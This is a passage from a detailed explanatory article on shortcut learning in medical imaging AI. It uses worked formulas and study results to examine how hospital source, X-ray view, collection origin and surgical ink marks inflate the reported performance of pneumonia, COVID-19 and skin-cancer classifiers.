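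Its pooled specificity of 70.6% is higher than the figure for either site, 23.4% at NIH and 45.1% at Mount Sinai, because the cut-offs differed. With a single cut-off, it would lie between them. If the test images had the same prevalence as the full collections, about 2,870 Mount Sinai images and 265 NIH images showed pneumonia. On the pooled set, a model can miss 5% of these 3,135 images, or about 157, and still reach 95% sensitivity. All 157 could come from NIH, which would be more than half of its pneumonia cases. The cut-off can therefore be high enough to leave most NIH images unflagged, which raises pooled specificity because about four in five of the healthy images come from NIH. Reaching 95% sensitivity on the NIH images alone requires a lower cut-off, which reduces specificity to 23.4%.

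The pooled model's internal AUROC of 0.931 overstated its performance at Indiana, where its AUROC was 0.815. That was still the highest of the three models at Indiana, although the intervals overlap widely, so pooling did not necessarily make the model worse for new hospitals.

### A baseline that sees only the hospital

After outside review, Zech and colleagues added a model that ignores the X-ray. It scores each patient with the pneumonia rate in their hospital's training data, so all patients at the same hospital get the same score, which is lower at NIH than at Mount Sinai. The model's AUROC on the pooled test set was 0.861.

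For two sites, the AUROC of such a baseline has a simple formula. Let a be the share of ill patients who come from the site with the higher prevalence, and b the share of healthy patients who come from it. The baseline ranks a pair correctly if the ill patient comes from that site and the healthy one doesn't, which has probability a(1 − b). It gives both patients the same score if they come from the same site, which has probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) and counts half. Adding these up gives

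AUROC of the site alone = ½ × (1 + a − b)

For Mount Sinai and NIH, a is about 0.915 and b is about 0.202, so the formula gives 0.86, in line with the reported figure. For the two-hospital rule with the marker in the corner, the formula gives 0.926, the same as counting the pairs. If all the ill patients come from one collection and all the healthy ones from another, as in some COVID-19 datasets, the baseline is 1.

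About 73% of the pairs in the pooled test set consist of an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH. By the same arithmetic, given its AUROC within each hospital, the model must have ranked about 98% or more of these pairs correctly to reach an overall AUROC of 0.931.

Developers can run this test on any pooled dataset. They choose a nuisance variable, which is a feature that shouldn't matter to the diagnosis, such as the hospital or the scanner. They fit a simple model to that variable alone, test it on the same patients as the real model, and publish both AUROCs. A pooled AUROC of 0.931 is much less impressive if the simple model reaches 0.861 than if it reaches 0.5, which is no better than chance.

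Developers also need the model's AUROC within each hospital to find out how well it separates ill from healthy patients, because the gap between the two figures does not measure this. The baseline is the pooled AUROC that a model can reach without using signs of disease. A model that ignored the hospital and ranked patients with an AUROC of 0.80 would score below this baseline but be more useful in a clinic.

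### Whether the network can tell where an image came from

A hospital's pneumonia prevalence helps a model only if the model can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would have done little to hide the hospital, because other parts of the image also revealed it. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that differences in how the images were acquired, processed or compressed might leave traces across the whole picture.

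Later work found the same in newer collections. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a classifier that distinguished four large public X-ray datasets almost perfectly. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) also found dataset bias in large, carefully curated open collections. Developers who run this test should keep a large dataset from dominating the result. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) does so by averaging the accuracy over the datasets, after preprocessing all the images the same way.

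A model can use an X-ray's source as a shortcut only if it can identify the source and the source predicts the disease. Zech and colleagues' network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department with 100% accuracy in portable X-rays. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so they warn that even a model for a single hospital could exploit such a difference. But 28,841 of these images came from the wards and only 2,235 from the emergency department. With those numbers, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.51 for predicting pneumonia from the department alone, which is barely better than chance.

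### Changing only the difference in prevalence

Differences in patients and labels could also have caused the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana. To test whether the model used the hospital as a shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the prevalence was the same for men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

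The hospital-only column below comes from the formula, on the assumption that each cohort's test patients had the same prevalences as its training patients.

| Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Hospital-only AUROC | Internal AUROC | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
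| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal and external AUROCs were nearly the same when prevalence was equal (P = 0.88), but the internal AUROC was significantly higher in all four cohorts with unequal prevalence. Indiana's patients and labels were the same throughout, so they can't explain why the gap is missing only from the equal-prevalence cohort. The gap also appears whichever hospital has more pneumonia, so Mount Sinai's looser labels are unlikely to be the cause.

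The external column suggests that unequal prevalence makes a model worse for new patients, as well as inflating its internal score. This is less certain than the internal results because, with 39 pneumonia cases, the intervals are wide. They run from 0.552 to 0.730 for the cohort in the first row and from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort.

### When a second hospital's data makes a model worse

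Developers often respond to a poor external result by adding data from more hospitals. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on four public collections of chest X-rays, each containing 100,000 to 243,000 images. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, they trained one model on data from one hospital and another on data from that hospital plus a second. They tested both models on patients from both hospitals. With 12 ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels, they made 108 comparisons.

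They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups of test patients (ill and healthy at each hospital). For the two-hospital rule it is 0%, despite the pooled accuracy of 92.5%.

Adding training data from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though half of the groups came from that hospital. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of training images the same, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons. Some of the benefit of adding a second hospital therefore came from having more images.

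To test whether the hospital was the cause, they looked at which patients the model became more accurate on and which it became less accurate on. A model that uses the hospital as a shortcut should do better on ill patients at the high-prevalence hospital and healthy patients at the low-prevalence one, and worse on everyone else. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy changed in exactly this way. A model that had only learned more about the disease would not be expected to get worse on either set of patients.

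For most labels, the loss was greater when the added hospital had a lower prevalence than the original. Adding a second hospital nearly always helped with an enlarged heart but often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder to see. Compton and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to use the hospital as a cue when the disease is hard to detect. Worst-group accuracy was generally low, with a median of 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia. Worst-group accuracy depends on the cut-off, and training on a low-prevalence hospital tends to lower a model's scores, so a better cut-off might recover part of the loss.

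The models also retained information about the hospital, although they were trained only to detect disease. Compton and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the networks' internal representations, and it could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals that had supplied no training data. The same representations gave 70–80% accuracy in detecting disease. A separate network, given only the central 8 × 8 pixels of an image, identified which of the four hospitals it came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

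One remedy is to balance the data by discarding images, usually healthy ones, from the hospital with the lower prevalence until both hospitals have the same prevalence. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had hurt performance, the balanced mixture beat the unbalanced one 45 times, but it beat the original hospital's data alone in only 33 of those. In the 61 cases where adding the data had helped, balancing reduced performance 26 times, probably because it discarded useful images. Balancing is worth trying, but the developer has to compare it with both the unbalanced mixture and the original hospital's data alone.

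Another option is to choose the added hospital more carefully. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths in intensive care from the records of 12 hospitals. They trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and used its score to measure how different the hospitals were. For one hospital, a model trained only on local patients had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. The score is only a rough guide, since its correlation with the change in performance between hospitals was −0.30. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not correlate significantly with the change.

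### Accuracy on the line

Zech and colleagues found the gap by testing at Indiana. It may seem reasonable to stop worrying about shortcuts if developers routinely test their models at one outside hospital and the models that do best internally also do best there.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provided much of the support for this idea in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained many models on the same data, measured each model's accuracy on an internal and an external test set, and plotted one against the other on a scale where the step from 98% to 99% is larger than the step from 50% to 51%. On many datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a rising straight line. For 1,060 models trained on a standard set of small photographs and tested on a newly collected version, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. For 162 models that classified satellite images, it explained 98.4%. Old and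 new types of model lay on the same line, and further training or more data moved a model along it.

External accuracy was usually lower than internal accuracy, so internal accuracy can still mislead despite the line. The line does suggest that developers can use internal accuracy to choose between models. Researchers also read it as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. If models often gained internal accuracy by learning relations that do not hold elsewhere, those with the highest internal accuracy would tend to have lower external accuracy, and the line would slope downwards or disappear.

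The original study had already found an exception in hospital data. Miller and colleagues included a dataset of tissue images in which models had to detect breast cancer that had spread, and the external test images came from a new hospital. Among models with 95% internal accuracy, external accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, so internal accuracy was nearly useless for choosing between these models.

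Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the slope. Public X-ray datasets have plenty of both. In one example from Rafferty and Rajan, the labelling software recorded pneumonia from a report that found nothing to suggest it.

A good result at one outside hospital may not carry over to another either. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models' results on pairs of external test sets, after removing the effect of internal performance. Good performance on one external set could go with good or bad performance on the other, depending on the model and the pair.

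### A subset in which better models do worse

Even at a single outside hospital, a positive correlation between internal and external accuracy may hold only on average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four public X-ray collections to decide whether an image showed any abnormality. They tested the models on 71,433 images from a fifth collection, from a hospital in Boston. The correlation was 0.86 over the whole external set. But in a subset of 55,000 images (77%), it was −0.60, so models that did better internally tended to do worse on the subset.

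They found the subset with a procedure called OODSelect (OOD stands for "out of distribution"):

1. Record for every model and every external image whether the model classified the image correctly.
2. Fix the number of images to select, S, and give each image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate each model's accuracy on the weighted images, and the correlation between this and the models' internal accuracy.
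4. Adjust the weights gradually to make the following sum as small as possible:

correlation + λ × (S − Σ sⱼ)²

The second term penalises any departure from the chosen number of images, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The weights end up close to 0 or 1, and the images with weights near 1 form the subset.

A procedure that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore selected the images using 60% of the models, chose between settings using another 20%, and calculated the reported correlations on the remaining 20%. Random subsets of 55,000 images had a correlation of 0.84, as did the 55,000 images that models most often got wrong, so the selected subset isn't simply a collection of difficult or mislabelled images. Its correlation remained negative, although weaker, when the models used for selection and testing had entirely different designs.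 The procedure doesn't produce a large subset from every dataset. In a collection of photographs and drawings, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below had 250 of 3,929 images.

These checks guard against a pattern that holds only for particular models. They give less protection against one that holds only for particular patients, because the same images were used to select the subset and to produce the final result. Nobody yet knows whether a new sample from the Boston hospital would contain a similar subset.

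The paper's plot gives a correlation of −0.60 for the subset of 55,000 images, but its detailed results give −0.46, with a standard error of 0.14. The correlation changes quickly around this size, from −0.83 at 50,000 images to −0.02 at 60,000. The result for 50,000 images, which is still 70% of the external set, is therefore more reliable.

The proportion of images without an abnormality was almost the same in the subset as in the full set (39% against 38%), so the procedure had not just picked out the healthy or the ill. Images labelled "Pleural Other", which covers various conditions of the lining around the lungs, made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. The two sets also differed significantly in sex, race and the presence of support devices. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged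 cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest that contains the heart. But the difference between 61% and 68% is modest, and a hospital couldn't use it to work out which of its own patients belong to the subset.

The negative correlation could also have a cause other than shortcuts. Hospitals label images differently, so a model that has learned the training hospitals' labelling habits very well may disagree more often with the labels in Boston. Salaudeen and colleagues are rightly cautious in the abstract of the conference version, where they write that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of images.

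The result doesn't show that any particular model is bad, because a correlation describes the direction of a trend across models, not the size of the differences between them. Suppose model X has higher internal accuracy than model Y. On 77% of the external images, X is right 70% of the time and Y 72%. On the other 23%, X is right 85% of the time and Y 60%. X is then more accurate overall, at 73.5% against 69.2%, and only two percentage points less accurate on the larger group. A hospital might reasonably choose X, unless the errors on the larger group were especially dangerous.

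In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. The correlations don't establish this, because even at −0.60, internal accuracy accounts for only 36% of the variation in the models' accuracy on the subset, so the best model internally could rank anywhere on it. To find out, a hospital has to measure that model's sensitivity and specificity separately in each group of patients it can identify.

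## COVID-19 X-rays whose positives and negatives came from different collections

In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, each hospital supplied both ill and healthy patients, so knowing the hospital only partly revealed the diagnosis. Many developers who tried to detect COVID-19 in 2020 used data in which the source of an image almost completely revealed the diagnosis. Because the disease was new and few X-rays of it were public, they took positive images from a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, which gathered X-rays from figures in scientific papers and from websites around the world. They took negative images from large older collections, such as the NIH's.

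*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) cites six papers whose models learned from positive and negative X-rays taken from different collections. Any systematic difference between the two collections, such as the images' lettering or cropping, then separates ill from healthy patients just as well as the disease does. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in a 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School.

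DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical training set from 112,120 NIH images and 408 GitHub images, 312 of which showed patients with COVID-19. All the images with COVID-19 came from GitHub, as did 96 of the 112,216 without it. A baseline that sees only an image's source therefore has an AUROC of ½ × (1 + 1 − 0.0009), or 0.9996. A model that detected the disease perfectly would score only 0.0004 higher, so an internal test can hardly be used to distinguish the two.

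A common remedy for differences between hospitals is to train a network on features that do not reveal where an image came from. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this can't work when the positives and negatives come from different collections, because any feature that separates positives from negatives also reveals the source.

### Half of the performance was lost elsewhere

DeGrave and colleagues called the rebuilt training set Dataset I. They also assembled Dataset II, which they expected to be much safer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain and were published by a single research team. Dataset II combined 96,270 negative images from one hospital with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals in the region. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset, kept all of a patient's images on one side of the split, and tested every network on both datasets.

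| Trained on | AUROC on held-back images from the same dataset | AUROC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I (NIH and GitHub) | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II (Valencia region) | 0.995 | 0.70 |

They describe the first drop as a loss of half the model's predictive performance. This makes sense if performance means the part of the AUROC above 0.5, which shrank from 0.492 to 0.26. (The Allen School article says that accuracy fell by half, but the measure was AUROC.)

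The networks trained on the Valencia images did no better, even though the positives and negatives came from the same region. The two groups still came from separate collections, made in different periods. Radiographers usually X-ray a standing patient from back to front, but often use the front-to-back view for people too ill to stand. In the published counts, the front-to-back view accounts for 58.1% of the positive images and 4.7% of the negative ones. By the same formula, a model that used only the view to classify images would reach an AUROC of 0.77 on Dataset II.

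DeGrave and colleagues tested two explanations other than shortcuts for the drop between datasets. The first was that the networks might have faced a harder task in Valencia, because X-rays in scientific papers probably show more obvious disease than those of everyone with a positive laboratory test. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had also seen signs of COVID-19. Networks trained with these stricter labels had an external AUROC of 0.74 instead of 0.70. The second explanation was that the networks were complex enough to learn incidental details, but simpler models, which might have been less able to do so, had a similar gap.

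### What the altered images add to the saliency maps

To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its influence on the model's output. Their method, Expected Gradients, calculates the influence of pixel i as

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

Here x is the patient's image, x′ is a comparison image from the COVID-negative training data, f is the model's output, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The calculation moves a fraction α of the way from the comparison image to the patient's and measures how sensitive the output is to pixel i at that point. It multiplies that sensitivity by the difference between the two images at pixel i, then averages over many comparison images and values of α.

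The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted places where radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19: the left and right markers, arrows that occurred only in the GitHub images, the corners of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

Such maps show which pixels influence the model's output, but not what information the model uses from them. Highlighted lungs might mean that the model detects disease, or that it is responding to a difference in contrast between the two collections. A highlighted corner is easier to interpret because no disease can appear there.

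Researchers also dispute whether the maps are reliable, since those made for medical models often fail to mark the diseased area. DeGrave and colleagues argue that this failure may be the fault of the models, not the maps. In 100 images, they replaced the 10% of pixels with the highest influence scores, and the output changed significantly more than when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen pixels. This is evidence that the maps describe the model accurately, but it doesn't explain what the highlighted pixels mean.

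They next trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into images that another network could not tell from positive ones, and the reverse. The generated versions had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a real change in disease would produce, but they also had different markers and borders. These changes show only how the collections differ, so the researchers gave the altered images to the original classifiers, which usually assigned them to the opposite class. The classifiers must have relied on something that had changed, but the lungs, markers and borders changed together, so the test can't separate their effects.

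Editing one feature at a time gives better evidence. The researchers exchanged the left-right markers of a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with that of exchanging 1,000 random patches of the same size. They report the outputs as log odds, which convert to probabilities:

| Edit | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | about 0.0001% | about 50% |
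| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | about 0.001% | 0.8% |

Each change was significantly larger than random patches would explain (P = 0.005 or less). The marker was enough to move the network's prediction for the negative image from near certainty to about even odds. But the network still classified the positive image as positive without its own marker, so it must have used other features of the image. The table describes individual images, so it cannot show how often a marker would change the result across a whole test set.

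The performance that remains at new hospitals may also depend on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If COVID-19 is more common in men at both, a model can perform better at both by recognising men. They conclude that only a minority of performance came from real signs of disease. That is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement, because AUROC doesn't divide neatly into genuine and spurious parts. They also want explanation methods to be a condition of clinical use. Their results suggest that these methods are better at revealing shortcuts than at ruling them out, since a model could still have used a shortcut even if its explanation map centred on the lungs.

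### Specificity with different negatives

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis*, showed the effect of the collections more directly by keeping the task the same and changing only the source of each class. They used NIH images from patients of all ages (average 47) and a collection of children's X-rays. Both contain normal and pneumonia images.

When the normal and pneumonia X-rays both came from the NIH collection, the VGG19 network told them apart with 77% accuracy. When both came from the children's collection, accuracy was 97%. When the normal images came from one collection and the pneumonia images from the other, accuracy was 100%, regardless of which collection supplied which class. The network could get every answer right without detecting pneumonia, by recognising the collection or by telling children from adults.

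Kim and colleagues then trained the network to distinguish 442 COVID-19 images in the GitHub repository from normal images. The COVID-19 images always came from that repository, but for some tests the researchers took the normal images from a collection they had not used in training.

| Normal images in training | Normal images in the test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
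| NIH | NIH | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| NIH | Children | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Children | Children | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Children | NIH | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

The network trained with NIH images flagged every normal X-ray from the children's collection as COVID-19. It had apparently learned to recognize NIH images and classify all others as COVID-19. The network trained with the children's images may have learned to classify adults as having COVID-19. ResNet50, which has a different design, also had a specificity of 0.00, both when trained with NIH images and tested on the children's images and when the two were swapped.

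Sensitivity stayed at 0.96 because the ill patients' images still came from the repository used in training. This does not show that the network detected the disease, since a network that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 1. Accuracy fell to 0.48 because half of the test images were normal.

A hospital would rarely test an adult model on children, but doing so shows how much specificity depends on whom the developer picked as negatives. By mixing normal images from the NIH and the children's collection in different proportions, a developer could report any specificity from 0% to 98% for the first network. None of these figures would apply to a clinic, where many people without COVID-19 have a cough, a fever or another lung disease.

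Pneumonia patients are closer to the people in whom a clinic would need to rule out COVID-19. Kim and colleagues used pneumonia images as the negatives and again tested VGG19 on a different collection from the one it was trained on. Its specificity was 0.09, and 0.50 when the training and test collections were swapped.

### None of the reviewed models was fit for clinical use

These faults were typical of the published work. A systematic review covered papers and preprints from January to early October 2020 that used X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. Of the 2,212 studies found, 62 remained after screening for relevance and adequate documentation. The reviewers judged none of the models potentially useful in clinical practice. They found a high risk of bias in 55 studies, and 48 had only internal validation. Sixteen used the same children's collection as Kim and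 colleagues for their controls, often without mentioning the patients' ages. One study's supposedly external test used a dataset that contained its training images.

The verdict covers only the first months of the pandemic, and it concerns the evidence for the models as much as the models themselves. A few of the models may still have reached hospitals. According to the Allen School, several hospitals installed one called COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. Alex DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or non-existent because doctors relied on laboratory tests.

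In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative images. A later British study came much closer to following this recommendation.

### Ten models retrained on data from British hospitals

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, retrained ten published designs, including COVID-Net, on 20,515 X-rays from a national database. The positive and negative images both came from British hospitals, and the positive labels came from laboratory tests. The researchers left out all images from the Leeds area so they could use data from a Leeds hospital trust as an external test set, and they added a second external test set from Granada, Spain.

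Many of the original papers had reported AUROCs above 0.90. After retraining, the ten models scored between 0.63 and 0.75 on held-back images from the national database, between 0.65 and 0.78 in Leeds, and between 0.59 and 0.71 in Granada. Most of the decline was already present on the national database images, where the collection no longer revealed the diagnosis, so moving to a new hospital does not explain it. Losing that clue does not explain the whole decline either, because some people who test positive have nothing visible on their X-ray.

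Harkness and colleagues then altered the Leeds test set to find out whether the models detected COVID-19 or pneumonia in general. They could do this only for patients whose records showed whether they had another kind of pneumonia. They made one version that excluded patients with other kinds of pneumonia and a second that counted all pneumonia as positive.

Removing the other pneumonias raised the positive predictive value of the best model, XCEPTION NET, from 34% to 98%, and its AUROC from 0.78 to 0.88. Higher prevalence explains almost all of the rise in positive predictive value. In the full Leeds set, 16% of images were positive. In the altered set, the reported accuracy, sensitivity and positive predictive value are consistent with one another only if about 88% were positive. At that prevalence, the model's original sensitivity of 65% and specificity of about 77% would give a positive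 predictive value of 95%.

AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so its rise is better evidence that the model had difficulty distinguishing other pneumonias from COVID-19. This evidence isn't conclusive, because sensitivity also rose, from 65% to 73%. Removing negatives can't change sensitivity, so the COVID-19 patients in the altered set must have differed from those in the full set.

XCEPTION NET flagged 73% of the COVID-19 images in the altered set and wrongly flagged 40% of images from patients with other pneumonias. A general pneumonia detector would have flagged both at the same rate. The reported figures imply that XCEPTION NET also flagged roughly 10% of images from patients without pneumonia. Its specificity was therefore about 90% for patients without pneumonia and 60% for those with another pneumonia, the patients a doctor most needs help with.

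All ten models separate COVID-19 from other pneumonias to some extent. Each had a lower AUROC when other pneumonias counted as positive than when the researchers left them out, as one would expect if the models gave COVID-19 higher scores. Harkness and colleagues are more pessimistic about four of the weaker designs because they compare results on the altered sets with results on the full Leeds set, which includes patients who are not in the altered sets.

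Even when a model does separate positive from negative images, it may rely partly on shortcuts. In the training data, 83% of positive images and 65% of negative ones used the front-to-back view, and XCEPTION NET raised more false alarms on images with that view. Saliency maps highlighted written annotations, breathing tubes and the wires of heart monitors. Cropping images to the lungs is a common precaution, but tubes and wires remain visible in the cropped images. With cropping, XCEPTION NET did slightly worse in Leeds, and its error rate on other pneumonias rose from 40% to 51%.

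The Granada images offer some evidence that the model detected disease, because they were all taken from the same view with the same type of scanner. XCEPTION NET missed 99% of positive patients whose X-rays looked normal to radiologists, about 94% of mild cases, 70% of moderate ones and 33% of severe ones. Its results would be unlikely to follow severity so closely if they did not depend on the lungs. Even so, it would be a poor test for a hospital to rely on, because it missed 70% of the Granada patients with COVID-19. Half of the Granada images were positive, so the reported accuracy of 63% and sensitivity of 30% imply a specificity of about 96%, compared with 77% in Leeds. Judged by specificity alone, the model did better in Granada, despite missing most of the positive patients there.

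## Skin cancer photographs with rulers and ink marks

The COVID-19 networks could use an image's source as a cue because researchers had taken images of ill and healthy patients from different collections. Doctors can create a similar cue in skin photographs, even within a single clinic, by placing a ruler beside a lesion or drawing on the skin around it.

Doctors measure lesions because treatment advice for skin cancer depends partly on their size, as Plastic Surgery Practice explains. In a survey described by Dermatology Times, 92% of dermatologists carried a ruler, and participants judged a lesion's diameter most accurately when the photograph included one. Surgeons use gentian violet ink to mark what they intend to cut out. A doctor who thinks a mole is harmless has less reason to measure it and no reason to mark it for surgery, though the survey doesn't show that dermatologists measure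 suspicious lesions more often than others.

If the doctor is worried, a surgeon removes the lesion and a pathologist examines the tissue, which provides the training label. The label may be correct, but rulers and ink marks in the photograph also reflect what the doctor suspected beforehand. Doctors' suspicions are often right, so melanomas tend to be photographed with rulers and ink, and a model can gain accuracy by detecting the rulers and ink. Such a model partly repeats the doctor's opinion, which is missing from photographs that patients take at home.

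The problem could arise even among lesions that all need surgery. In *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, the researchers kept photographs with surgical marks. They thought the marks mattered less because their data contained no benign lesions, but they acknowledged a theoretical risk that doctors outline the more suspicious-looking melanomas, such as thick ones.

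### The same moles with and without ink

Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a neural network that already had European approval as a medical device. It was trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument held close to the skin. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without gentian violet ink on the skin. They also cropped the ink out of the images by hand.

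The last column follows from the reported specificities.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Benign moles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 | 17 of 107 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 | 58 of 107 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 | 3 of 107 |

Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. Accuracy fell from 86% to 55%, and positive predictive value from 56% to 28%. Sensitivity rose because the network flagged one more melanoma. Without ink, it flagged 22 of the 23 melanomas, so it had learned to recognise the disease as well as to respond to the marks.

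AUROC fell much less than specificity because ink raised the scores of melanomas and benign moles alike, which mostly preserved their ranking but pushed many benign moles over the cut-off. A higher cut-off could restore much of the lost specificity if every lesion in a clinic had ink beside it, but if only some did, no single cut-off would suit images both with and without ink. Specificity at a fixed cut-off is also unstable in other fields. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of abnormal chest X-rays in which it ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets.

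The lesions were the same, so differences between patients can't explain the lower specificity. Why the network responded to ink is less certain. Winkler and colleagues used heat maps to link the marks to the false positives, and suggest that melanomas in the training data may have had ink marks more often than benign moles. But blue areas within a lesion are also a recognised sign of melanoma, so a network trained without images of surgical ink might mistake the ink for disease. Counting the marks in the training images would help decide between these explanations.

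Cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. The network flagged only 3 benign moles in the cropped images and 17 in the unmarked ones, and the 95% confidence intervals for specificity don't overlap (92.1% to 99.0% for cropped images, 76.0% to 89.8% for unmarked ones). Cropping also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the picture, and either change could have helped.

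### Why an ordinary test set can miss the effect

Specificity on a mixture of marked and unmarked images is a weighted average, as it was for the two hospitals. If m is the share of benign moles that have ink beside them, the network's expected specificity is

(1 − m) × 84.1% + m × 45.8%

If doctors mark 5% of benign moles with ink, specificity is 82.2%, only two points lower than without any ink, so the difference would be easy to miss. If they mark half, specificity is 65%, and in a clinic that marks every mole before photographing it, specificity is 45.8%. A random split gives the test set about the same proportion of marked benign moles as the training data.

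The marks on melanomas don't reveal the problem either, because they raise the model's melanoma score, which is correct for those lesions. Because melanomas are marked more often than benign lesions, the model learns to associate ink with melanoma, but the test set contains few marked benign lesions for it to misclassify.

Such networks had done very well in ordinary comparisons with dermatologists. *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer* summarises one by Haenssle and colleagues, who tested a network trained on more than 100,000 images against 58 dermatologists. The dermatologists had a specificity of 71.3% from the dermoscopic image alone and 75.7% when they also had clinical information and photographs of the patient. The network's specificity was significantly higher in both cases. A specificity of 45.8% would be poor for a dermatologist, although the figures aren't directly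 comparable because Winkler and colleagues photographed different lesions.

### Where the ruler claim comes from

The story that a skin cancer model learned to recognise rulers is better known than the ink experiment, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Kelly and colleagues attribute it to "one study", in which an algorithm was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the image contained a ruler. They cite the same reference for a model that classified moles about as accurately as dermatologists.

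The claim seems to have started with a remark by Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist and one of the algorithm's developers. He told Dermatology Times that the algorithm was more likely to classify a lesion as cancer if there was a ruler in the image, because lesions photographed with rulers were more often malignant in the team's dataset. He offered this as a small example of bias and gave no figures. Later writers often cite *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a journal letter that Novoa co-wrote. Its abstract discusses the opportunities and pitfalls of such tools in general and doesn't mention rulers.

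Even if Novoa's observation is accurate, it doesn't show that the algorithm used the rulers. Suppose 40% of the lesions photographed with a ruler are malignant, compared with 10% of the others. A model that diagnosed every lesion correctly without using the rulers would flag 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, so it too would be more likely to call a lesion cancer if there was a ruler in the image.

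Separating the two explanations requires comparing the model's output for the same lesion with and without a ruler. The ruler's influence is plausible, since ink marks affected a similar kind of model, but it is the developers' observation about their own system, not an experimental result.

### Changing only the cue

The comparison that the ruler claim lacks is a perturbation test. The investigator changes only the suspected cue, keeps the patient the same, and counts how many of the model's decisions change. For benign lesions, let b be the number that the model flags only when the cue is present, and c the number that it flags only when the cue is absent. With n benign lesions, the cue lowers specificity by

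(b − c) / n

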